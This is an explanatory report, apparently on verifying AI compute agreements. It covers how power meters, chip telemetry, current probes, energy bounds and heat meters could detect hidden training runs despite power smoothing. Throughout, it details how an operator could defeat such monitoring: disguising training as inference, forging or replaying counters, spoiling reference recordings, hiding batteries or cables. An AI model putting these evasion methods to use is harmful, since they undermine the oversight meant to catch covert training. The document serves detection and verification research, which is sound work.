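An operator could try to hide the rhythm by making the battery charge and discharge erratically. But the battery's fluctuations would appear on the two meters with opposite signs, so adding the records cancels them and recovers the load. The meters' clocks must be synchronized for this to work. An error of 10 milliseconds would leave about 6% of any battery fluctuation with a one-second period.

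The inspector also has to meter all of the storage. In the hybrid system that Mohammadi and colleagues simulated, the battery handles slow changes and the supercapacitors handle fast ones, so a meter on the battery alone could miss the training rhythm completely. If both share a connection to the site, one meter at that connection is enough.

A rhythm in the battery's record is no better proof of training than a rhythm in the building's, because a regular bulk job would also make the battery cycle.

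### When the storage is inside the rack

The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks sit in the power shelves, which convert incoming alternating current to direct current for the servers. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of power problems and solutions, notes that storage in the rack filters a power swing before it leaves the rack but does not reduce it at the source. The servers and the direct-current supply behind the shelf still carry the swings, and NVIDIA builds them to tolerate this.

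Meters on the switchboards and panels are then too far upstream, and a meter on the storage is impractical because each rack has several shelves and the capacitors are inside the power supplies. The inspector would have to measure the rack's internal supply instead, between the shelves and the servers. For a rack that draws 49 kW at about 48 volts, the current there is about 1,000 amperes, and a 100 MW site has some 1,540 such racks. Meta's engineers connected an oscilloscope only to a rack's input and still judged that too intrusive to repeat across the fleet.

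Inspectors may not need to go that far at every site, because the capacitors can't fully cover a long, deep pause in each training step unless the chips also use a power floor. They could run a known load on a few randomly chosen racks for an hour and measure it on both sides of the shelves. If a useful share of the rhythm got through, panel meters would be enough, at least until the operator changed the settings.

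Smaller capacitors on the server boards matter less, because they only buffer disturbances far shorter than a training step.

NVIDIA's planned 800-volt design would also leave fewer of the usual places for a meter, because it would remove layers of switchgear, transformers and distribution units.

### Filler work, generators and hidden cables

Moving the meter closer to the chip does not help against filler work, because filler work changes the chip's own power draw without cycling a battery. A probe on the chip's supply cable may pick up faster fluctuations from the work, but the original power pattern is gone at all seven metering points.

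The inspector also has to account for any on-site generators. *EasyRider* puts the ramp rate of a fast gas turbine at 10 to 20 MW per minute, so a turbine can't adjust its fuel quickly enough to follow training steps. But its heavy rotor gives up or absorbs a little energy whenever the load changes suddenly, so the generator carries part of each swing, and the grid and battery readings no longer add up to the load. The inspector can either meter every generator or rely on meters at the switchboards, as long as those are on the chip side of the point where the generators connect. At a site with no grid connection, meters at the generators' terminals replace the utility meter.

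Hidden cables are worse, because racks on an unmetered cable appear in no record. Inspectors could search for such cables and, as Baker and colleagues suggest, compare the measured power with the site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat. An operator could also hide a battery on the chip side of the meter. At the 100 MW site whose draw drops to 70 MW once a second, a single battery would have to absorb 21 MW and would be hard to hide. Split across 1,540 racks, the load is about 14 kW per rack, and each unit could pass for an ordinary power supply. Inspectors therefore need to open some racks even if all the meters are outside them.

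### Checking one level against another

An inspector can check meters at two levels against each other. The readings on the panels below a switchboard, plus losses, should add up to the reading on the switchboard. If the switchboard supplies more than that total, there is an unmetered branch. If it supplies less, the panels have another source of power. If the averages agree but the swings are smaller at the upper level, there is storage in between. When the meter on a declared battery does not account for the difference in swings, the inspector should look for a second battery.

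Meta already makes this kind of comparison when it checks the readings from its rack power supplies, which overstate the draw, against sensors on the panels. An inspector who trusted the power supplies' readings could miss an unmetered branch. If the readings were 5% too high, a branch drawing that extra 5% would make the totals match.

Meta corrects the error by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which comes closest to the panel sensors. This works for measuring energy but discards the timing within the minute, so the corrected data are useless for finding a rhythm. The readings also pass through equipment that the operator controls. An inspector therefore needs separate meters at both levels.

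Cooling limits how closely meter readings at different levels can agree. Meta sets aside 300 kW of each switchboard's 3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems, but these systems can briefly need more on hot days. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* warns against subtracting a fixed amount for such overhead, because the operator controls the fans and the chips' idle states and could hide computing in the difference. Suppose an inspector can estimate the cooling load on each switchboard only to within 100 kW. Across 40 switchboards, that leaves 4 MW unexplained, enough for about 80 racks or 2,900 GPUs. Metering the panels that feed only racks avoids most of this problem, which is the best reason to pay for 500 meters instead of 40.

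The probe on the H200 card can help identify the work a chip is doing, but it can't be used to add up the chip's energy. It measures current but not voltage, and it does not respond to steady current or to anything slower than 34 Hz. Kimpson used the same type of probe.

### Seals and secrets

All of this assumes that the meter readings are accurate. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls everything behind the meter, including the wiring, but that the verifier owns the meter and tampering with it leaves visible evidence. Neither safeguard has been used much in AI data centers. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures. They consider tamper-evident packaging, which shows that someone has opened it, much easier to make than packaging that nobody can open.

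Tamper-evident seals work only if someone checks them, but inspectors can check a random sample. A hidden run on 16,000 GPUs would need about 440 racks, or 110 panels with four racks each. If the operator had tampered with the meters on all 110, inspectors who checked 20 of the site's 500 panels at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the meters were at the switchboards instead, there would be only 40, and inspectors could check them all.

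To reassure the operator that the meters contain no spying equipment, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, and that the operator scan the meters and take apart a random sample. The meters would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as international nuclear inspectors do.

Even a meter that works as intended can reveal too much if it is close to the chips and fast enough. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. A switchboard meter that takes ten readings a second of the combined power of more than a thousand chips records far less detail. It still reveals how busy the site is, which a company may consider a trade secret. If the storage is inside the racks, the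 operator has a stronger case for refusing meters between the storage and the chips. An agreement could avoid that dispute by requiring new sites to smooth power at the switchboard or further from the chips, but it would have to exempt racks that come with built-in capacitors.

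## What can sensors next to the chip still tell?

A meter on a building can detect one strong sign of training, the shared rhythm of the training steps. A sensor beside a single chip can detect much more. The chip reports its own memory use and data traffic, and the current in its supply cable changes thousands of times a second as the chip switches between kinds of calculation. Some of these signs may remain even when an operator has flattened the chip's power draw.

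Three studies from 2026 tested what an inspector could learn from sensors next to the chip. They used single chips or single servers with up to eight GPUs, so none involved a large training run.

### What the chip reports about itself

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, sampled once a second. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Collecting them barely slows the running job, and they contain no code, training data or model weights.

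The study covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

Each half-minute of readings was reduced to 166 features, such as the average power, how regularly the power pattern repeats and how quickly the memory fills up. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used these features to classify whether the chip was training. It was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

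That false-alarm rate is too high for constant monitoring. A day has 2,880 half-minutes, so a chip doing only permitted work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to combine many samples before acting, or raise the threshold and miss more training.

A rule based only on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would not reliably separate training from inference. In 101 of the 286 inference setups that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100, that ratio fell within the range of training. Their classifier therefore also has to use how the readings change over time.

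They improved the classifier over five rounds, each time designing new disguises against the current version and then retraining it on examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise, and the final classifier detected every family it had examples of. A real inspector will also meet disguises that nobody has recorded, so they repeatedly left one family out of the training examples and tested the classifier on it. For disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, it detected 95.2% on average. Two families were designed with that knowledge, and it detected 87% of one and 43% of the other, which mixed LoRA fine-tuning with a large amount of inference. A much simpler disguise, which kept the chip's utilization low, reduced detection to 59%.

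Training spread over several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better for all four families tested. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the data that GPUs exchange during training. But the nine readings don't include traffic on the fast links between GPUs, so the classifier probably detected the exchanges by their effect on other readings, such as dips in power. Filler kernels and power floors fill those dips, so this is one of the results that smoothing is most likely to weaken.

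The study also has no examples of a system serving many users at once, which would be most of the work in a building declared for inference. It lists this as a gap, along with training across several servers and disguises that use custom low-level GPU programs.

### Who controls the readings?

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, 2026) warn that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity. An operator hiding training could replay the readings from a day of genuine serving, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier would not help against this.

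Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on three protections:

- a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with
- a digital signature on the readings, tied to the chip and the moment, so that nobody can substitute old ones
- a check that the monitoring software is the approved version

According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, tamper-resistant ways to read such counters and verifiable monitoring firmware do not exist yet. The 98.2% is therefore realistic for a cloud company monitoring its customers from a host it controls, but not yet for a government monitoring the chips' owner.

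An outside power meter offers a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own during 49 workloads. For undisguised work, the power at the wall was about 0.97 times the GPU's reported power plus 76 watts, with a typical error of 38 watts. An inspector could use this comparison to catch a crude forgery of the power reading, but not of the other eight readings. Several disguises also made the computer's main processor work hard. The GPU's readings missed this, but the gap between wall power and reported GPU power grew from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts.

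Monfared and colleagues' approach needs no trusted counters. The verifier sends the chip a problem at an unpredictable moment and times the answer. If another job is using the chip, the answer comes late. They designed four kinds of problem to test the chip's capacity for parallel work, step-by-step work and matrix multiplication, and to check whether its memory is free.

A late answer shows that the chip is busy but not what it is doing, and the researchers describe the results as indicators rather than proof. The method suits chips that an operator has declared idle, such as the thousands of GPUs that Ant Group kept loaded without any users. Smoothing could make the results misleading, because a filler kernel also competes for the circuits that multiply matrices. The memory test should be more reliable in that case, because the filler that Ardestani and colleagues describe uses almost no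 memory.

### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings a second. The traces cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three forms of training, and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

Their random forest first classifies the work as AI or not, and then classifies AI work as training or inference. Its 30 features describe the shape of the signal, not its size. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

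The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training, because inference has no such phase. During the forward and backward passes, the chip does a lot of arithmetic. When it updates the parameters, it spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so the current fluctuates less and its fluctuations shift toward lower frequencies.

The probe does not have to be very fast, because almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. At two bytes per reading, keeping that fraction would cut the data from 1.7 terabytes to 6.6 gigabytes per chip per day. Taking fewer readings should also reveal less about the model itself, which matters to an operator who fears spying.

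They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways:

| Class of disguise | Caught without examples of any disguise | Caught with examples of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing in inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA fine-tuning with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The ranges show how much the result depends on which models the test includes. For the four models with reported slowdowns, the disguises reduced training throughput by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need 39% to 226% more time to process the same data.

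The weak result for LoRA has a simple cause. The update takes up only about 1% of the recording, and features averaged over all five seconds hardly register it. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the update directly. It measures the depth of the deepest dip in the signal,

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median level),

and relabels a trace as training if the dip is deep enough and consists mostly of low frequencies. The second condition excludes moments when the chip is merely idle. With this rule, the forest caught 98% to 100% of the LoRA cases.

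They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings. When they calibrated it on some recordings and tested it on others, false alarms rose by about 0.6 percentage points for the basic forest and 2.5 for the one trained on disguises.

The method has not been tested under the conditions of a large run. Every trace contains at least one complete optimizer update, but some large runs take up to ten seconds per step, so a five-second recording could miss the update. Large runs can also split the update across many chips, which would shorten it on each one. All the inference in the study resembles prefill, and none of it generates text piece by piece, which is what a chip serving users does most of the time.

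### Comparing a chip with its declaration

Both studies use a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training. Scher and Thiergart proposed instead comparing the signal with reference recordings of declared work. Kimpson tested this method, which he calls a signature check, using the same kind of probe, also on one H200.

An operator can defeat a classifier by making training look different from the examples the classifier learned from. A signature check doesn't use examples of training or of disguises, so to defeat it the operator has to make training look like the declared work.

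The tradeoff is that an alarm from a signature check shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have been training, a physics simulation or an honest mistake. In Kimpson's tests, undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

His check works as follows:

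1. The inspector records the chip while it generates text, processes prompts and sits idle.
2. A program called an isolation forest splits these recordings again and again at random values of random features. A sample unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few splits, so it gets a high score.
3. A second set of declared recordings sets the threshold, at the score that 5% of them exceed.
4. During monitoring, the program scores the latest five seconds once every second. It raises an alarm when three of five scores in a row exceed the threshold.

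Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. On one day, he alternated training with declared inference in episodes that lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The check detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds from the first training step to the alarm. It also flagged every sample from three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, with training taking about a quarter, a half or three quarters of the time.

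It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of text generation, so the result is compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour while the chip serves users.

The margin between the scores and the threshold was also small. Training that shared the chip equally with inference came closest to passing as declared work, with a lowest score of 0.658. A different choice of calibration recordings could have put the threshold as high as 0.641. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the training to get below the threshold, or LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest case for both classifiers. His model had only 168 million parameters.

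He also fitted a classifier to recordings from the same chip, and it did nearly as well. Classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not transfer reliably. The version trained on disguises flagged all of his honest prompt processing as training. The version trained without disguises rarely made that mistake, but it missed every sample of the training run that shared the chip equally. An inspector using either version at a new site would not know in advance which error to expect.

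Inspectors probably wouldn't need a probe on every chip. At the 100 MW site with 55,000 GPUs, a hidden run on 16,000 of them would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of 20 randomly chosen chips. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 20 probes would raise about two false alarms an hour in total, whereas a real run would keep the alarm on for as long as it used the chip. But the operator must not know which chips have a working probe, or it will run the declared work on those chips. The inspectors could put identical sealed housings on many chips and leave most of them empty.

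### When the reference is wrong

A signature check depends entirely on its reference, which the inspector records while the operator runs the work. Kimpson therefore tested what happens when the reference is incomplete, or when the operator secretly trains during the recording. He distinguishes loud failures, in which the check raises alarms on declared work, from silent ones, in which it misses hidden training and raises no alarm.

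| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes found | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation only | All shared-chip samples flagged | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation only, but idle time also used to set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| 5% training in the recordings that set the threshold | Every sample of the equally shared run missed | Fewer flags than before |
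| 7% training in the recordings that the model learns from | Every sample of a full fine-tuning run missed | No sign of a problem |

A loud failure wastes time, but the inspector at least knows that something is wrong. The silent failure with idle time happens because the model has never learned the pattern of an idle chip, so it gives idle samples very high scores. The threshold is then set high enough to tolerate those scores, which also puts it above the scores of training, so training raises no alarm.

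Very little training is enough to spoil a reference. In the 5% test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of declared work. An honest mistake, such as forgetting that a small fine-tuning job is running, could do as much damage as adding training on purpose.

The inspector can test the check by running known training on the chip. A working check flagged all of it, while one spoiled by idle time flagged only 0.17%. But ordinary training is a poor way to detect a threshold that is slightly too high. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the run that shared the chip with inference. The known training therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as a hidden run might.

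Kimpson also advises inspectors to witness the recording and spread it over several days. Comparison with a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of honest text generation from other days. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier make the recordings on its own chips so that the operator cannot spoil them. The signatures would then have to carry over from one chip to another, which is where the classifiers had trouble.

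### What honest mixing does to the check

A signature check works best for an operator that runs the same few workloads repeatedly. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the check flagged all of it, although it is an ordinary part of serving. A cloud company that serves dozens of models would have to record every one of them, and repeat the recording whenever it changed a model or its serving software. If jobs also share chips, through MPS or time-slicing, the company would have to record the combinations too. Twenty workloads can form 190 different pairs, and each pair can divide a chip in a range of proportions. Kimpson did not measure how much the work of recording grows as an operator declares more workloads.

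Permitted training is a deeper problem. A system like DeltaServe fine-tunes small additions to a model while it serves users, so even an honest reference for it contains training. The effect is much the same as when an operator spoils the reference on purpose, because the check then treats training as declared work. In the test with 7% training, LoRA runs still set off the alarm but full fine-tuning did not, so the damage depends on the kind of training, and the inspector could not know in advance which kinds the check would miss. A classifier does not solve this, because it would correctly report training all the time.

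At such a site, the amount of training matters most, and a sensor on one chip can't measure it. An agreement could instead require the operator to set aside groups of chips for serving alone. The signature check would then only have to recognize a short list of declared work on those chips, and the operator could mix jobs freely elsewhere under a different kind of inspection. However, the operator could not earn money by running other work on the reserved chips during quiet hours.

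### Which kinds of smoothing reach the chip?

Energy storage in the rack or further out, such as the battery in *EasyRider* or the capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks, doesn't change the current the chips draw, so it should not affect any of these methods.

Filler kernels and power floors do change what happens at the chip, but they should affect some readings much more than others. The effects below follow from how the designs work, since nobody has measured them:

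| Reading | Likely effect of a filler kernel | Likely effect of a power floor |
|---|---|---|
| Power and temperature | Higher and steadier | Higher and steadier |
| Chip utilization | High even while training waits | Little or none |
| Memory in use | Small, constant increase | None |
| Traffic with the host computer | Little, apart from the frequent counter readings that Firefly needs | None |
| Fast fluctuations in the current | Adds fluctuations from its own arithmetic | Unknown |

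Memory use and host traffic are therefore the most promising of the nine readings when smoothing is on. But Rahman and Tajdari regard power as a valuable clue and don't report how well their classifier would do without it.

These sensors might also detect a power floor. If a chip reports almost no work but still draws most of its rated power, something is burning energy on purpose. The inspector would at least learn that smoothing is on and roughly how high the floor is.

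Whether a probe on the supply cable can still detect training depends largely on whether power smoothing hides the dip in its signal during the optimizer update. The probe does not respond to steady current, so the dip reflects a drop in fast fluctuations rather than in power. A circuit that burns power evenly could raise the chip's draw without restoring those fluctuations, and the dip would remain. A filler kernel is more likely to hide the dip, because it would run while the update leaves the arithmetic circuits mostly free, and its matrix multiplications would add fluctuations of their own.

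Filler work could also mislead Gargiulo and Kulp's forest at its first step. Their examples of non-AI work include plain matrix multiplication, which is what filler kernels do. If filler made up much of a recording, the forest might classify the recording as non-AI work and never test it for training. An inspector should ask the operator to explain any large amount of non-AI work.

A signature check needs a reference recorded with the same smoothing settings the operator will use later. If the operator turns on a filler kernel after the recording, the check will probably flag honest serving as undeclared. If the filler is already running during the recording, the check should accept it. But serving and training would then share a large component, which could narrow a gap between them that was already small in Kimpson's tests. Operators should therefore have to declare their smoothing settings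 and report changes, and inspectors should run known training under each setting to confirm that the check still flags it.

### Has anyone tested commercial smoothing?

Apparently, none of the three studies used Firefly, Meta's filler or NVIDIA's power floor. Both probe studies used the H200, which is older than the Blackwell chips on which NVIDIA introduced its power-smoothing controls. Rahman and Tajdari had access to Blackwell chips, including the B200, but report no tests with power smoothing turned on.

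Several of the disguises resemble smoothing in part:

| Tested change | Where the researchers measured | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lower clock speed (Rahman and Tajdari) | On-chip readings | 98%, without examples of this disguise |
| Idle padding (Rahman and Tajdari) | On-chip readings | 98%, without examples of this disguise |
| Throttling (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Supply cable | 74–92% without examples of any disguise, 100% with examples of others |
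| Padding (Kimpson) | Supply cable | At least 99.9% |
| Lower power limit (Kimpson) | Supply cable | At least 99.9% |
| Filler work in the pauses (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated building meter | 100% |

Of the methods tested on real chips, a lower power limit is probably the most similar to power smoothing. It reduces the highest draw, while a floor raises the lowest, so both narrow the range in between. But a chip with a lower limit can still fall to its idle level when it has to wait, which a floor prevents. Padding is less similar, because it adds gaps where smoothing would fill them. The filler work that Kimpson and colleagues simulated is the most similar in kind, but their simulation covers only a rhythm on a building meter, not a chip's memory or the fast fluctuations in its current.

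Rahman and Tajdari also tested a disguise that used a feedback controller to adjust the chip's utilization, somewhat as Firefly reacts to a fall in activity. The original classifier caught none of it. After training on other disguises, the classifier caught 80%, and with examples of this one it caught all of it. If smoothing behaves similarly, inspectors should not use a classifier that was never trained on smoothed power, but they may be able to fix the problem by recording some and training the classifier on it.

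A single card never waits for others, so it has no deep pauses to fill, and a useful test would need several connected servers, with probes on a few chips and on-chip readings from every chip. Researchers could run the same training and serving jobs with smoothing off, with a filler kernel, and with power floors at different levels. Choukse and colleagues have already run a power floor on GB200 hardware with an artificial load, so the main additions would be real training and serving jobs and a sensor fast enough to record the optimizer update.

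## Do total energy and heat give training away when the swings are gone?

Power smoothing changes when a site draws energy, but it can't reduce the energy the work needs. A battery returns almost everything it absorbs, and filler work adds to the total. The 50,000-GPU job that averages 26.6 MW uses about 640 megawatt-hours a day, whether its draw swings every second or stays flat. An ordinary electricity meter records that total well, and nearly all of the energy leaves the building as heat. An inspector who can no longer detect the power swings might therefore try to recognize training by its total energy use or heat output.

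### Does training need three times the energy of serving?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is a fundamental constraint on anyone hiding a training run. Serving a token takes only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times the computation of serving it and, they conclude, about three times the energy. An operator can use that energy at another time or train less, but it can't update the model without the backward pass.

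The argument holds "for the same number of tokens processed", and a power meter doesn't count tokens. If serving one token takes energy *e*, a site that serves *n* tokens and trains on *m* tokens uses

*E* = *e*(*n* + 3*m*).

Training on one billion tokens uses as much energy as serving three billion, so an operator that trains on one billion can report three billion served and the site's energy use will match the report.

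To catch this, the inspector needs a trustworthy count of the tokens served. Answers to users leave the site over the network, so the inspector could compare the operator's count with outgoing traffic or customers' bills. But a company can also use a model internally to grade documents or generate training data, and most of that text may never leave the site.

The factor of three is also more reliable for computation than for energy. Chips draw power while they wait for memory during decode, so generating a token can use more energy than the arithmetic alone would. This narrows the energy gap between serving and training.

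### How much computation fits one energy total?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, counts arithmetic operations instead of tokens. The three researchers calculate how many undeclared operations an operator could perform before its energy use became too high for its declared work to explain. They describe a chip's power draw as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The meter records only *P*. Many cheap operations can draw the same power as a few expensive ones.

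The energy per operation varies a great deal. On one A100, the researchers measured 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory location:

| What changes | Most expensive setting relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Where the data sit in memory | 1.04 times |
| Clock speed and voltage | About 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |

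Longer numbers need wider circuits. Data values matter because transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches few of them. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy of each switch grows with the square of the voltage. Across all 60 combinations, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

The calculation assumes that the inspector can confirm by other means that the declared work really ran, and in the declared number format. The limit on hidden work then follows in three steps:

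1. An honest operator that performs *C* declared operations might use as much energy as *r*ₕᵢ*C* plus the highest plausible overhead. The inspector has to accept any total up to that amount.
2. A concealing operator might perform the same operations at the lowest cost, *r*ₗₒ, with the lowest overhead.
3. It can spend the difference on hidden operations, which cost at least *r*ₕ each.

If Δ*E*₀ is the range of the overhead energy, the energy limit is

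hidden operations ≤ [(*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ)*C* + Δ*E*₀] / *r*ₕ.

Hidden work also has to fit on the chip. If declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's peak capacity, at most 1 − *h* of the time is free. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs *γ* times as fast as the declared format, the capacity limit is *γ*(1 − *h*) times the chip's peak in the declared format. The bound on hidden computation is the smaller of the two limits.

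### A worked case on one chip

An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose declared work uses 42% of that, or 131 trillion per second. Measured energy use for 16-bit work ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the declared work could draw from 144 to 287 watts. The uncertainty is therefore 143 watts, and the overhead adds another 41 watts.

The hidden operation that uses the least energy is an 8-bit multiplication of zeros, at about 0.51 picojoules. The 184 watts could therefore power about 361 trillion hidden operations per second. The chip has 58% of its time free and works twice as fast in the 8-bit format, so it could perform about 362 trillion per second in that time. Both limits are 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity.

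That is the worst case for the inspector, as the same formula shows at other levels of declared use:

| Share of capacity in declared use | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound on hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

A lightly used chip has plenty of spare capacity for hidden work but little declared work to explain the energy that work would use. A fully used chip has enough declared work to explain the energy but little spare capacity. The formula doesn't depend on when the chip draws its power, so a battery that flattens the draw leaves the bound on hidden work essentially unchanged. Declared filler work would raise the bound, because the inspector has to allow for the filler's energy and hidden work could replace the filler.

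### How much can an operator really hide?

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that operators may be unable to reach. The calculation combines the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the hidden work that uses the least energy, which might not be possible at the same time. It also uses the manufacturer's peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers achieved, the figure would be 0.91.

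They therefore tested a real case of concealment on a second A100. An honest run and a cheating run performed the same declared operations in ten seconds and used nearly the same energy. The cheating run used data that took less energy to process, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, it hid operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's declared capacity, compared with a calculated limit of 0.72.

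Those hidden operations used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. The test shows that a large number of operations can escape an energy check, but useful training would use more energy per operation, so less of it could be hidden.

If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, which the researchers consider a reasonable assumption for a frontier training run, the bound falls to 0.66. But according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the group estimates the size of data centers, most frontier training uses 8-bit floating point. The A100 gains no speed from that format, but newer chips do, so an inspector should not rely on the 16-bit figure for them.

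### Why do the two arguments point in different directions?

Rahman and Tajdari hold the number of tokens constant and compare the energy of training and serving, while Kimpson, Baker and Graham hold the declared work constant and let the energy per operation vary. Both approaches need a trustworthy account of what the operator declared, which energy alone does not provide.

Even a perfect token count would not show whether a site was training. Suppose the inspector knows how many tokens the site served but has to allow for the full range of energy that 16-bit arithmetic can use per token, which varies by a factor of about two. An operator at the low end would have about as much energy left over as it used for serving. Training on a token takes three times as much energy as serving one, so the operator could train on one token for every three it served. A real model can't consist entirely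 of zeros, so the true range should be narrower.

The inspector can narrow it directly by running the declared work again on trusted hardware and measuring its energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* works out how far this and other restrictions would lower the worst case:

| Restriction, added to those above it | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|
| Inspector confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
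| Inspector runs the declared work again, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a real piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| Chip is never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

Each of the lower figures depends on a condition that is hard to meet. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the operator's clock speed, which no deployable method can verify. Without that knowledge, the bound stays near 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the energy per operation on the inspector's hardware differs from the operator's by only 0.05 picojoules. Measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2% to 3%, but other types of chip may not match as well. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

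The drop to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work that no inspection can confirm. The researchers ran part of a language model on real text with 8-bit numbers and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. A different model or a more efficient program could use less.

Even a bound of 0.059 would allow a sizable hidden run. The figure is a share of peak capacity, and training commonly uses only about half of a chip's peak, according to Baker and colleagues. So if the result applied to a site with 55,000 GPUs, hidden training could occupy about 6,500 of them. The researchers have not extended the bound from one chip to a whole site, where the operator could choose which chips did the declared work. A meter outside the chips would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the overhead range.

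### Counting hours instead of energy

Baker and colleagues describe a method that avoids the energy per operation. The inspector uses the power meter only to count the hours in which chips are active. The declared work then explains

declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilization)

of those chip-hours. If an operator claims 1,000 chip-hours for work that an efficient operator could do in 500, it has to explain the other half.

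This suits training, which developers already work hard to make efficient, but it suits serving poorly. The eight serving chips that Gao and colleagues measured averaged 18.9% compute utilization. If the inspector assumed that 50% was achievable and counted the chips as active throughout, the declared work would explain only 38% of the chip-hours, although the operator had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help operators become more efficient, but a company that serves users still needs spare chips for busy hours.

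### What does a heat meter add?

In a liquid-cooled building, an inspector could measure the same energy on its way out. The heat carried by the cooling water is

heat per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise.

To carry away the heat from the job that averages 26.6 MW, water that warms by 10°C would have to flow at about 640 kilograms per second. An error of 0.2°C in the measured temperature rise would shift the power estimate by 2%, or 0.5 MW, the average draw of about 1,000 of the job's GPUs. Errors in the flow reading, and heat that leaves in air instead of water, would add to the error.

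Cooling responds too slowly to show the training rhythm. If the water in a cooling loop mixes fully and is replaced every minute, a swing that repeats every second would shrink to about 0.3% of its size. The job's 28 MW swing would change the water temperature by only about 0.03°C. A five-minute pause would be almost fully visible. Heat can therefore show how hard a site is working and for how long, but filler work produces heat too.

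Measuring heat has one advantage over metering power at the grid connection, because energy storage doesn't smooth the heat from the chips. If a training run crashes and a large battery lowers the site's grid draw over ten minutes, the cooling water would start to cool within about a minute. A power meter between the battery and the chips would show the crash sooner and more precisely.

If there are trusted power meters near the chips, measuring heat is mainly useful for checking that nobody has bypassed the meters. Power from a hidden cable or an unmetered generator still leaves the building as heat. Baker and colleagues recommend comparing heat with metered power but give no figure for the error in that comparison. If the heat and power readings at a 100 MW site with 55,000 GPUs could agree only to within 5%, a hidden feed could supply about 2,750 GPUs without being noticed.

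### Finding undeclared sites by their cooling

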